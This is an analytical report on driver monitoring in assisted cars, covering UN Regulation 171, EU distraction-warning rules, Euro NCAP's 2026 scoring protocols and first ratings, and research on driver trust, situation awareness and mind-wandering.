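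BMW later obtained an approval under Regulation 171 itself. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany, and possibly in the world, to gain one for hands-off driving. Potter's *BMW Expands Hands-Off Driving To 21 Countries With New OTA Update* reports that the Motorway Assistant works at up to 130 km/h and can change lanes by itself at interchanges, while a camera tracks the driver's gaze and head position. BMW expects the system to cover 21 countries by the end of 2026, including Germany, France, the UK and several outside Europe. A software update has also made it available on about 4,000 kilometres of motorway-like roads in Germany. BMW says its customers have driven more than 300 million kilometres hands-off since 2023. This figure shows heavy use, but judging safety would also require a crash rate and a comparable group of drivers.

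Tesla's system goes further than either. RDW approved it in spring 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that EU-wide approval would bring hands-off driving to cities and rural roads. In its questions to RDW, ETSC noted that the system appears to exceed even what the 02 series allows.

The Dutch approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, but other countries may choose to recognise it. Drivers may now use the system in seven EU countries, according to Auto Bild's *Wann entscheidet die EU über Teslas assistiertes Fahren?* EU-wide approval requires a vote by member states, which could come on 15 December 2026 according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). France intends to vote in favour (Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026)).

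RDW argues that continuous, strict monitoring makes Tesla's system safer than other assistance systems. ETSC asked RDW to publish the evidence, citing research by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found no convincing safety benefit from assisted driving beyond what automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention already provide. The two claims are compatible, because a closely monitored system could be safer than a poorly monitored one and still no safer than an ordinary car with good emergency braking.

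### Distraction warnings in ordinary cars

The EU's distraction warning must also work when no assistance is switched on. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the car to warn a driver who has looked at a defined low area of the cabin for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds at lower speeds down to 20 km/h. Either limit may be 1.5 seconds longer when conditions such as the driver's appearance or the lighting make detection harder.

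The low area lies more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and excludes the windscreen, the windows and a margin around them. The official test includes the instrument cluster and the infotainment display where they fall inside this area, so Mütze slightly overstates the problem in complaining that this definition limits the rule to looks at the lap or feet and leaves out the touchscreen. But a screen mounted high on the dashboard can fall outside the area, as can a phone clipped beside it.

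The test requires at least one driver, who must have no glasses, hat or facial hair other than eyebrows, unless the manufacturer chooses to allow them. A system could therefore pass and still struggle to monitor a bearded driver in glasses.

The distraction warning may switch itself off while a Level 2 system with its own suitable driver monitoring is active. If a motorway driver looks down at her lap, the car must warn her after 3.5 seconds when she is steering herself, but may wait five seconds when the assistance is on. However, Regulation 171 covers looks in every direction irrelevant to driving, including at that high-mounted screen.

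Regulation 183 makes the distraction rule available to countries outside the EU. Regulation 182 does the same for systems that detect signs of fatigue. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) traces it to an EU rule of 2021. Neither regulation is about supervising automation, so a driver can get these warnings in a car that never steers itself.

### Two seconds or five

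Mütze wanted Regulation 171 to set the limit for a first eyes-on request at 3.5 seconds, or preferably two. The lower figure comes from a naturalistic driving study, in which researchers record people's everyday driving. In 2006, Klauer and colleagues found that looking away for more than two seconds, for any purpose, at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash compared with normal driving.

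Five seconds is two and a half times that long. Mütze traces the figure to the EU distraction rule, which adds a 1.5-second allowance for difficult conditions to a base of 3.5 seconds. Regulators presented the five-second figure as a simplification, but it gave every driver the extra time that the EU had reserved for difficult conditions. ETSC argued against it, but the published regulation kept it.

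Manufacturers wanted longer limits partly to avoid false alarms, the issue TRL heard most about when it consulted seven carmakers, six suppliers and Euro NCAP. A driver checking a blind spot or waiting for a gap at a junction may look sideways for several seconds while driving well. Someone looking at the far side of the windscreen can still see the road ahead out of the corner of her eye. If the car warns her on an empty motorway in daylight, she may stop trusting the warnings and turn them off.

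TRL found some support for this. The research behind the two-second limit mostly concerns drivers who look down at a phone or a device in the car and lose sight of the road. It is less clear how long a driver can safely look sideways. That is a good argument for a limit that depends on direction, which some of the companies proposed, but it does little to justify the EU rule. The EU counts only looks into the low area, where the evidence for two seconds is strongest, and still allows 3.5 or six seconds.

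There is also less reason to worry that drivers will turn off the warnings in Level 2 cars. The EU lets drivers deactivate the distraction warning, but under Regulation 171 the assistance works only if the car can monitor the driver. A driver who dislikes the warnings therefore has to give up the assistance too, or find a way to fool the camera.

A better objection to applying the two-second figure directly to Regulation 171 is that the 2006 study by Klauer and colleagues covered people who were steering for themselves. A car with assistance on stays in its lane while the driver looks down, so a two-second glance away may be less dangerous than it was for those drivers. But drivers tend to look away more when the car is steering, and a rare situation that the system cannot handle may arise while they do. The 2006 study cannot show which effect is larger.

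The six-second limit at lower speeds is harder to defend. A car travelling at just under 50 km/h covers about 80 metres in six seconds, roughly what it covers in 3.5 seconds at 80 km/h, so the two limits look consistent if judged by distance alone. But Mütze points out that people drive at 20 to 50 km/h mostly in built-up areas, among cyclists and children, where 80 metres is a long way to travel without looking.

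A limit on the length of a single glance also misses drivers who look away often but briefly. TRL cites another threshold from Klauer and colleagues, a total of more than two seconds looking away within any six-second window. Three 0.8-second looks at a phone in that window would exceed it, although none comes close to any limit in the EU or UN rules. Most of the systems TRL examined detected only single long glances, because it is hard to tell a driver who keeps checking her phone from one who keeps checking her mirror.

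Norway's criticism is more about the evidence than the number of seconds. In January 2026, China asked the UNECE working party whether, before amending Regulation 171 again, it had any evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafts the regulation replied that each new series of amendments adds uses for the technology and is not meant to correct safety problems in the last one. This did not answer the question, since a new use can create a new safety problem. The working party's chair said the regulation was expected to improve safety and welcomed data from any delegation. In May, when the group discussed highway-like roads, Norway asked what the safety benefit would be.

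## Driver state: how Euro NCAP scores attention

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) classifies a driver as distracted once their glances away from the road total 10 seconds within a 30-second period, however short each glance is. Neither the EU nor the UN sets a numerical threshold for repeated short glances.

The protocol, now in version 1.2, offers points for detecting certain driver states and responding to them. A manufacturer may decide that some of those points are not worth the cost. Euro NCAP now divides its rating into four stages of 100 points each, and driver monitoring accounts for 25 points in the first stage, "Safe Driving". Under the previous scheme, drowsiness and distraction alerts were worth two points, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*.

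### Transient and non-transient states

A driver who is looking at her phone can become attentive again by looking up. Euro NCAP calls this a transient state. A drowsy or drunk driver needs time away from the wheel to recover, so her state is non-transient. The 25 points cover eight states:

| State | What the car must detect | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 s | 5 |
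| Short distraction | Repeated looks away that add up to 10 s within 30 s | 5 |
| Phone use | Repeated looks at a mobile phone | 5 |
| Drowsiness | A level above 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, or an equivalent | 2 |
| Other impairment | Effects of alcohol or drugs, for example, with no set threshold | 2 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 s | 2 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 s or more | 2 |
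| Unresponsiveness | Eyes closed for 6 s or more, or no look back at the road within 3 s of a distraction warning | 2 |

For long distractions, the manufacturer chooses a trigger point between three and four seconds, which is stricter than the five seconds in Regulation 171.

Euro NCAP's limit for short distractions, ten seconds in 30, is more lenient than the two seconds in six that Klauer and colleagues used. The proportion is the same, but the longer window lets a driver make up for a few bad seconds by watching the road afterwards. She could read her phone for 2.9 seconds out of every ten and stay under both of Euro NCAP's limits. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 105 metres during each look. Manufacturers may use other methods of detecting repeated glances, so some cars may still detect this behaviour.

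Euro NCAP has a basic and an advanced test for phone use. In the basic test, the phone is in the driver's lap, on her knee or in a holder. In the advanced test, she holds the phone up near her view of the road or in front of the instruments, so her eyes hardly move. The camera has to distinguish reading from driving by a small difference in gaze angle.

On the Karolinska scale, people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9, so the car has to estimate the rating from outward signs such as blinking. Sleep is easier to detect. The protocol describes it as unconsciousness due to fatigue, but the car only has to detect that the driver's eyes have been closed for three seconds. This is a good proxy because few drivers shut their eyes that long for any other reason, though open eyes are much weaker evidence that a driver is paying attention.

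### The manufacturer's dossier

Much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, which must send Euro NCAP a dossier on the system at least two months before testing begins. The dossier must show that the system works for drivers from their late teens to age 80, from small women to tall men, and for all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. It must also show that the system works for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, and in light from 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux in bright sun.

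The system has to cope with face masks, thick-rimmed glasses and beards more than 15 centimetres long. This is far more demanding than the EU's distraction test, which needs only one clean-shaven driver without glasses. Euro NCAP lets the system stop working for some other obstacles, including caps, long fringes, heavy eye make-up and very dark sunglasses, as long as the car informs the driver within ten seconds. Whether sunglasses count as dark depends on the wavelength the camera uses, because lenses that look black may still let infrared through.

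The manufacturer must report how often its system detects each state, but the protocol sets no minimum. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests these values:

| State | Cases detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 80%, or 60% when only the eyes move towards a mirror or the instruments | 1 in 20 hours |
| Short distraction | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Phone use | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
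| Drowsiness | 40% | 1 in 2 hours, including alerts for other impairment |
| Microsleep | 40% | 1 in 100 hours |
| Sleep | 40% | 1 in 200 hours |
| Unresponsiveness | 60% | 1 in 1,000 hours |

The guidance labels the figures "indicative only and NOT a pass criteria". A system that matched them would still miss six out of ten sleeping drivers in the manufacturer's data.

The false-alert figures for the most serious states are also hard to verify. The guidance suggests 60 to 200 hours of test driving, half by day and half by night, which is enough to check a rate of one false distraction alert in 20 hours. A system that mistakes an alert driver for an unresponsive one could stop the car on a motorway for no reason, and the suggested rate for this error is one in 1,000 hours. But if a system drove for 200 hours without making it, the manufacturer could be 95% confident only that it happens less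 than about once in 67 hours.

The guidance also suggests using few test subjects. For detection, it suggests two people for each pair of skin types and one from the shortest 5%. Manufacturers may use more, but these numbers are too low to show whether a system works less well for some groups than for others.

An alert counts as false only if the driver's behaviour did not meet the manufacturer's definition of distraction. Suppose a driver on a motorway watches a lorry through the side window for three seconds because it seems about to pull into her lane. Euro NCAP lists the side windows as unrelated to driving for long distractions, so a warning would count as a correct detection, but as related to driving for short ones. The difference makes some sense because drivers usually check for traffic in brief looks, but the detection rate still measures agreement with a definition, not whether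 the driver was paying attention.

### Owls, lizards and closed eyes

Laboratories then check a sample of the manufacturer's claims. In the track tests described in Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a driver travels in a straight line at 20 to 80 km/h, watches the road for four seconds and then looks at a target such as the glovebox or the central screen. She does this in one of two main ways:

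- An "owl" movement turns the head towards the target, with the eyes following. The driver has up to 0.48 seconds to complete it.
- A "lizard" movement shifts the eyes while the head stays almost still. The driver has up to 0.16 seconds.

Lizard movements are harder to detect because head tracking alone would miss them. In another test, the driver leans over, as if to pick something up from the passenger's footwell or look at someone in the back.

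Euro NCAP randomly selects at least half of the targets that the manufacturer claims to cover, excluding those related to driving, such as mirrors. It also randomly picks a baseball cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses or a face mask for the driver to wear. The warning for a long distraction must come within 0.2 seconds of the time the manufacturer declared. The tolerance for repeated glances is two seconds either way.

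In the sleep test, the driver closes her eyes for up to seven seconds with her head upright. This shows that the camera can detect closed eyelids in a driver who is awake. A driver who is really falling asleep may slump or let her head drop, which could make her eyes harder for the camera to find. Drowsiness and intoxication have no standard track test, so Euro NCAP awards the four points based on the dossier unless it decides to investigate further.

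The laboratory does not test in rain, or while driving towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight. These limits help make the test repeatable, but they exclude the glare that can blind a driver-facing camera. Most of the evidence that a system works in strong sunlight therefore has to come from the manufacturer.

### Earlier braking for a distracted driver

Warnings can earn at most 7.5 of the 25 points. The other 17.5 are for cars that use the camera's estimate of the driver's state to change how they brake, steer or stop, whether or not the driver responds to a warning.

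Euro NCAP requires the collision warning or the automatic emergency braking to act at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted or impaired driver than for an attentive one, to allow for slower reactions. A car travelling at 80 km/h covers 4.4 metres in that time. If the car brakes itself at 9 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, starting 4.4 metres sooner lets it stop just short of an obstacle it would otherwise hit at 30 km/h. If the manufacturer brings forward only the warning, the benefit depends on the driver reacting to it.

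The change must take effect within one second of continuous looking away. A driver who looks at the central screen for two seconds gets no distraction warning, but the car is already set to act sooner. The car may return to normal once she has watched the road for at least a second, and she must not be able to override the change.

This approach also helps with a problem carmakers raised about the EU's distraction warning, that a long look away may be part of good driving. Euro NCAP gives no points for warning a driver who looks at a mirror for three seconds, but it gives points if the car brakes earlier while she looks. The car does not have to judge whether she had a good reason to look away, because she may miss the vehicle ahead braking either way.

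Lane support depends on whether the driver is attentive. If she is distracted, the car must keep itself from drifting out of the lane. If she is attentive, the car may reduce or suppress lane support so that it does not pull against her when she moves over to avoid a pothole. A car that mistakes an attentive driver for a distracted one may warn or brake slightly too soon, but the opposite mistake may leave her without lane support when she needs it.

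The coupling also affects other parts of the rating. A manufacturer may choose to have some frontal collision tests run with the driver distracted or her state unknown, so that the result reflects the more sensitive setting. A driver classified as attentive would normally get the later response. That is reasonable if the classification is correct, but less so if the camera has failed to detect that she is reading a phone.

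When a driver falls asleep, the car may respond by switching on adaptive cruise control and lane centring. It then starts a Level 2 system because the driver has stopped supervising, even though such a system needs a supervising driver. This is still better than switching the assistance off, as happens under Regulation 79.

Assistance is only a temporary measure, and an unresponsive driver should trigger an emergency function. The car stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead while it slows to a stop or to less than 10 km/h. It may also move to a slower lane or the hard shoulder. A driver counts as unresponsive six seconds after closing her eyes. The car then begins a distinct warning and must start the emergency function within five more seconds. At 130 km/h, it would cover about 400 metres in those 11 seconds. The original version of Regulation 171 allows 18 seconds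 for a driver who looks away. But Euro NCAP's points are optional, and the emergency function earns only two.

### The balance principle

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) covers Level 2 assistance. Euro NCAP publishes its grade for these systems separately from the star rating because buyers usually pay extra for them. The grade depends on a score out of 200, half for "Assistance Competence" and half for "Safety Backup", which covers collision avoidance, blocked sensors and drivers who fall asleep or stop responding. A car needs 100 points for the lowest grade, "Entry", 120 for "Moderate", 140 for "Good" and 160 for "Very good".

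Euro NCAP scores a car out of 100 for how well it controls its speed and steering, and out of 100 for how well it keeps the driver engaged. The lower score becomes the car's Assistance Competence. For example, a car that scores 85 for assistance and 60 for engagement has an Assistance Competence of 60. If it also scores 75 for Safety Backup, its total is 135, which earns a "Moderate" grade. Better steering would not raise the total, but raising engagement to 85 would bring it to 160 and the grade to "Very good". Euro NCAP calls this the balance principle and reasons that a more capable system has to do more to keep its driver involved.

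Driver monitoring is worth up to 25 of the 100 engagement points. Five are for detecting hands on the wheel, and a car that relies only on steering torque gets none of them. The other 20 are for detecting distraction and responding to it. A car that only warns the driver can earn 15 of these, and four more if it locks the driver out of the assistance for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. These points are capped at 20, so a car with full marks for warnings and interventions gains nothing from a lock-out. Regulation 171 allows the lock-out to come much later.

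Euro NCAP also makes a concession on timing that fits poorly with the balance principle. When the assistance is on, a car may wait up to 4.5 seconds instead of three before warning of a long distraction. It must keep the three-second limit for manual driving in at least one kind of situation where the driver's engagement is critical, such as complex traffic. The longer wait is perhaps acceptable when the car is holding its lane, but it lets the driver look away for longer just when she is most likely to be tempted to.

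Another 25 engagement points depend on how well the car cooperates when the driver steers. Testers steer the car as if around a pothole at 72 km/h, and then partly into the next lane. Both manoeuvres must require little force. The assistance must stay on through the pothole manoeuvre and resume by itself after a lane change. If it switched off each time, drivers would have a reason to avoid steering. This test comes closer than any camera test to checking whether a driver can overrule the car, but it does not check whether the driver would notice the pothole.

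The remaining 50 points concern what the manufacturer and the car communicate. A system with "assist" in its name earns ten points, twice as many as for detecting hands, while names containing "auto" or "pilot" earn none. The rest depend on the advertising, the handbook and the displays that show whether the assistance is on. Clear information matters because a driver who thinks the car drives itself is unlikely to supervise it. But under this scoring, a car could earn 75 points for engagement without monitoring its driver. A car with full marks for everything that does not require a driver-facing camera could total 165, enough for "Very good".

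The weighting affects scores in practice. Under the earlier version of the protocol, Euro NCAP (2024) gave BMW's Driving Assistant Professional 76 out of 100 points for driver engagement. The system earned 48 of the 50 points for consumer information and system status, but only 28 of the other 50.

A car with assisted driving gets none of the 25 monitoring points in the star rating unless it earns at least half the points for driver monitoring and at least half for cooperating with the driver's steering. This applies even if the assistance is an optional extra.

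### The first ratings

Euro NCAP published its first results under the new rules on 8 July 2026, for the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT. Both received five stars.

| | BMW iX3 | Zeekr 7GT |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | 56% | 100% |
| Impairment | 100% | 80% |
| Driving controls | 100% | 20% |
| Safe Driving overall | 73% | 79% |

The BMW's 56% would be 8.4 of the 15 points for transient states. Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) reports that the car's monitoring was good at detecting fatigue and impairment but less sensitive to short-term visual distraction. The Euro NCAP results page for the car is more favorable, stating that the system "scores well" for both. The star rating alone does not show that the car lost nearly half the points for distraction.

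The Zeekr's 80% probably means that it earned eight of the ten points for non-transient states. It may have lost the two points for detecting alcohol or drugs, since Euro NCAP praised its handling of fatigue and drowsiness without mentioning intoxication. Its low score for driving controls is more striking. Euro NCAP notes on its results page that many key controls are on the central screen. This gives the driver more reasons to look away, even though the Zeekr was the better of the two cars at detecting when she does. Detecting distraction is worth 15 points, while the placement and design of all the car's controls is worth five.

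Euro NCAP (2026) rated four more cars in September, giving five stars to the Aion UT, Geely E2 and Leapmotor B05. The Cupra Raval scored 58% for Safe Driving and received four stars with standard equipment, but scored 72% and received five stars with an optional safety pack. Another nine SUVs earned five stars in November, according to Bouchaala's *Neuf SUV cinq étoiles à l'Euro NCAP, record de protection* (2026). Manufacturers have been able to adapt to the new rules, but the ratings do not show whether the monitoring has reduced crashes, which would take data from cars on the road.

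### Annoying warnings

Some drivers have already complained about the warnings. Euro NCAP criticised the Chinese brand Deepal for responding to complaints about its S07 by letting drivers permanently disable the distraction alerts instead of fixing the problem.

Euro NCAP attributed several of the 2026 changes to consumer feedback about irritating warnings and intrusive interventions, according to Autocar's *New NCAP crash tests target "annoying" ADAS, reward buttons*. The new rules require the monitoring to switch on at the start of every journey and to take more than a single button press to turn off. However, if the car also intervenes, it may stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one. That is a fair compromise, since earlier braking does not irritate a driver until the car needs to brake, but it means a driver may get only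 one distraction warning on a four-hour trip.

The July 2026 test procedure added an evaluation on public roads, which is not in the contents list of Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2025). The test driver records unnecessary alerts, such as a distraction warning while she is looking at the road. If these alerts are a serious problem, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the points for driver monitoring.

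Reducing unnecessary warnings without missing real distraction is difficult. Before the first tests, Euro NCAP's Schram singled out the iX3 to CarExpert as a car that intervenes only when necessary and leaves attentive drivers alone (*BMW iX3 to be among the first models*). The car then scored 56% for distraction. This behaviour and the score may be unrelated, but a system that tolerates more short glances will generally be less annoying and less sensitive. In November 2026, Euro NCAP's Matthew Avery was still promising to improve driver assistance (McNamara, 2026, *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped*).

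### Designing to the test

A published scoring scheme also encourages manufacturers to design for the score. A Euro NCAP representative acknowledged to Auto Express that there is "a formula to get five stars" and that the whole industry knows it. In response, he said, Euro NCAP would vary the scenarios in its driver assistance tests from 2026 to find out how sensitive the systems are to changes.

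The driver monitoring tests use random targets and accessories, which makes it risky to claim a capability that a car lacks. But the targets, the four accessories and the time allowed for each movement are all published. A manufacturer could train software that recognises a clean, quick turn of the head towards the glovebox but misses a driver who turns slowly to look for a bag on the passenger seat.

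Palao, Fredriksson and Lenné (2023) explain in *Euro NCAP's Current and Future In-Cabin Monitoring Systems Assessment* that Euro NCAP developed its first test of direct driver monitoring, introduced in January 2023, with experts from carmakers and suppliers. Lenné works for Seeing Machines, which makes driver monitoring systems. Carmakers and suppliers know well what the cameras can do, but they also have an interest in tests that their products can pass.

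The new road evaluation should make it harder for a system that works only on a test track to succeed. However, under the procedure, the test driver is instructed to record false warnings, not distractions that the car missed. She could hardly test for missed distractions, because she would have to distract herself in real traffic, for example by reading a phone.

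## Attention: what eyes and hands leave out

Cameras and wheel sensors detect where a driver's eyes and hands are. To avoid an obstacle that the car has missed, the driver must also notice it, understand what it means and realise that the car will not deal with it. Any of these steps can fail while she is looking in the right direction:

- She may look without perceiving. Thinking about an argument at work, she checks her mirror and does not notice the motorcycle in it.
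- She may perceive without understanding. She sees the car ahead change lanes abruptly but does not realise that it is going round something.
- She may understand without expecting to act. She sees a broken-down van in her lane and knows that it is not moving, but waits for her own car to brake.

### Situation awareness and the loop

Researchers usually discuss these failures in terms of situation awareness. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2019) adopts Endsley's 1995 definition, which has three parts: perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", understanding what they mean, and projecting "their status in the near future". In an assisted car, the driver has to predict what her own car will do as well as what the traffic will do. The driver waiting behind the van therefore lacks situation awareness too,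 even though she has seen the van and knows it is stationary.

The phrase "out of the loop" is older. Merat and colleagues found it in a 1972 patent for controlling aircraft by computer, and later writers used it so loosely that it could mean letting go of the wheel, daydreaming or both. Their own group, which included people from universities, carmakers and the US road safety agency, settled on three definitions:

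- In the loop: the driver is in physical control of the car and is monitoring the driving situation.
- On the loop: the driver is not in physical control but is monitoring the situation.
- Out of the loop: the driver is not monitoring the situation, whether or not she is in physical control.

A driver who steers by hand while reading a message is out of the loop. Monitoring, in this sense, requires the driver to pay attention and to understand how the situation will develop. Physical control means a direct link between what the driver perceives and how she steers or brakes, so it is doubtful whether a hand resting on a wheel that the car is turning would qualify, though Regulation 171 would count it as motoric engagement.

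Merat and colleagues treat being in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop as points on a continuum. At Level 3 the driver is out of the loop by design, while at Level 2 she is supposed to stay at least on the loop.

### Twenty-one crashes on a test track

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested whether drivers who look at a hazard also act on it. They recruited 106 employees of Volvo Cars, none of whom worked on automated driving, for three experiments on a test track in Sweden. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h.

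After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved round an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag. The obstacle had been briefly visible about 11 seconds before the XC90 would reach it, and then the car ahead hid it again. Once that car swerved, the XC90's driver had about three seconds, or 60 metres, to steer or brake.

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Crashes |
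|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief request to supervise | None | None, because the car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 5 |
| 3, first half | 30 | Classroom training | Eyes on the road | 7 |
| 3, second half | 30 | Classroom training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 9 |

In the experiments where the car did not brake, 21 of 76 drivers hit the obstacle, or 28%.

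In Experiment 1, nothing reminded drivers to supervise, and 11 of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once. The longest look away lasted almost 40 seconds, during which the driver gazed at the centre of the steering wheel. Another driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared and pressed the accelerator when asked to brake afterwards.

The reminders in the other two experiments largely solved this problem. From 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers had their eyes on the road 93% of the time on average, compared with 76% in experiment 1. An experimenter in the back seat watched each driver's face on video and triggered the reminders according to fixed rules, so the results do not depend on how well a camera works. The first warnings in experiment 3 came at least as early as Regulation 171 now requires. Drivers got a warning with a sound after looking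 away for 3.4 seconds, and those in the hands-on group got a message after five seconds without touching the wheel.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later timed the same 76 drivers' reactions from the video. All but one had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, but a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel and almost half never began to steer.

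### Expecting the car to act

The drivers who crashed saw the obstacle. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' mistaken expectation that the car would avoid it, as it had coped with everything else. One driver explained not intervening "because I trusted the car". On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, against 3.8 for the others.

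Classroom training made little difference. The 60 drivers in experiment 3 had taken a half-hour course on the system's limits, where they learned that it did not detect objects on the road and watched a video of a case in which the driver had to brake or steer. Most took the course between a day and two weeks before the test, and 16 still crashed. Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have influenced them more than the course did.

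A visible fault did not make drivers wary either. In experiment 2, the car drifted slowly into the next lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers did not stop it. Five of the 16 hit the bag 15 minutes later.

The timings in Pipkorn and colleagues' analysis are the best evidence for the expectation account. All 21 crashes occurred among the 46 drivers who gave high trust ratings. Drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same time, just over seven seconds before the obstacle. But the typical high-trust driver began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. At 70 km/h, the high-trust driver was then about 21 metres from the obstacle and the low-trust driver about 37.

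Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers judge when to act by how fast an object's image grows on the retina as the car approaches it. A driver who expects to brake for herself acts when the image grows faster than it should, but one who expects the car to brake tolerates more growth while she waits for it to respond, and has little room left by the time she recognises the error. They cite an earlier experiment in which adaptive cruise control failed without warning, and drivers braked later than those using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. The mechanism fits both results, though the Volvo experiments were not designed to test it.

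This explanation calls for caution. The drivers rated their trust after the event, when those who had hit the rubbish bag had a motive to say they had trusted the car. Ten of the 21 also said they had not noticed the obstacle until the car ahead swerved, although their eyes had been on it when it first came into view, which suggests that they at first failed to perceive it. Victor and colleagues mention this as an alternative explanation but think wrong prediction more likely. The distinction hardly matters for a regulator, since a gaze camera would have passed these drivers in either case.

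The 28% figure is not a crash rate for real roads. There was no other traffic, two test leaders sat in the car, and some drivers said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in experiment 2 said they had decided not to intervene. People would presumably try harder to avoid a real car. But owners use these systems for months, not half an hour, so they have far longer to learn to trust them.

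*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, provides similar evidence without using Volvo staff or rubbish bags. Drivers using hands-off assistance were not consistently slower than drivers who were steering to first look at a hazard, such as a pedestrian approaching the road. However, they began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, with less time left before a collision.

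### Whether holding the wheel helps

Pipkorn and colleagues found no support for the main argument for a hands-on rule, that holding the wheel lets drivers steer sooner. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed (30%), as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%). Experiment 3 gives a fairer comparison because both groups had the same training. In that experiment, nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, as did seven of the 30 who did not have to.

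Of the 30 drivers under the rule, 28 were holding the wheel when the analysis began. The group typically started to steer 1.3 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without the rule, a difference small enough to be chance. Because reaching for a steering wheel takes a fraction of a second, and the drivers without the rule had several seconds when they could have done it but did not, the delay was in deciding to act.

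But groups of 30 are small. By a rough calculation, the crash figures in experiment 3 are compatible with a hands-on rule that cuts the crash rate by 15 percentage points and with one that raises it. A stationary object is also only one kind of hazard. If the car suddenly steered the wrong way, a driver with her hands on the wheel might resist by reflex, before she had time to form any expectation. Pipkorn and colleagues raise this possibility and point to a 2017 study by Llaneras and others, in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road then had to hold the wheel. Those drivers coped better when the car silently drifted out of its lane.

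A hands-on rule may still be worthwhile because it is hard to type on a phone with both hands on the wheel.

### A gaze that is too steady

A driver whose mind is elsewhere may look at the road more than an attentive one. Carsten and colleagues reproduce measurements of drivers' gaze on a motorway, with and without a task that required the drivers to remember sounds. During the task, the drivers' gaze concentrated around the centre of the road and they looked around much less. Carsten and colleagues report the same narrowing when drivers' minds wander. In *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, Halin and colleagues (2025) review earlier research and add that cognitively distracted drivers glance less often at their mirrors and speedometer.

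A test that measures how long a driver looks away can misjudge attention. An attentive driver repeatedly looks away from the road ahead to check her mirrors, a junction and a lorry on the slip road. A driver who stares at the horizon while rehearsing a job interview never looks away, so a timer of the kind in Regulation 171 would never start. Scoring the drivers by the share of time they spent looking ahead would wrongly rate the distracted one as more attentive.

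Phone calls raise the same difficulty. *Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior* reports that, in earlier experiments, talking on the phone delayed drivers' responses to what they saw whether or not they held the handset. Euro NCAP's test for phone use would not detect a hands-free call, because the driver doesn't need to look at the phone.

The Volvo experiments provide some evidence linking a steady gaze to crashes. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) examined how 54 of the drivers behaved in the half-hour before the obstacle. Drivers who paid little attention to the road were more likely to crash, but so were those whose gaze was unusually concentrated on the road centre and those who were slow to look up after a reminder. An algorithm that combined all three patterns was very good at identifying the drivers who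 crashed. It still needs testing on other drivers, because an algorithm fitted to 54 people may rely on patterns peculiar to them.

Narrow gaze alone would be an unreliable sign of mind-wandering, because an alert driver on a straight, empty motorway has little reason to look anywhere but ahead. Mind-wandering also does not always narrow the gaze. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, which covers research outside driving, reports that when people's minds wandered as they looked at pictures of scenes, their gaze spread more widely, each fixation lasted longer, and they blinked more.

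### Detecting a wandering mind

Researchers who want to build a detector first need to know when a driver's mind was wandering, and drivers often do not know this themselves. *Automatic detection of mind wandering in a simulated driving task* describes the two available methods, which are interrupting people to ask and having them report whenever they notice their minds wandering. Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues (2017) used the first method in *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*. Their participants drove a monotonous 20-minute stretch of simulated motorway twice a day for five days, and at intervals a tone prompted them to say whether they were thinking about driving. They often were not, and the frequency did not change measurably over the week. These participants were steering the car themselves, and supervising a car that does the steering is even duller.

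Mind-wandering probably has serious consequences. *The distracted mind on the wheel* links crashes on real roads to a general tendency to mind-wander and to disturbing thoughts at the time of the crash.

Carmakers told the European Commission some years ago that their cameras could not detect cognitive distraction, and Carsten and colleagues agreed in 2023 that no system on sale could do so. Laboratory results have since improved, but under conditions very different from those in a family car.

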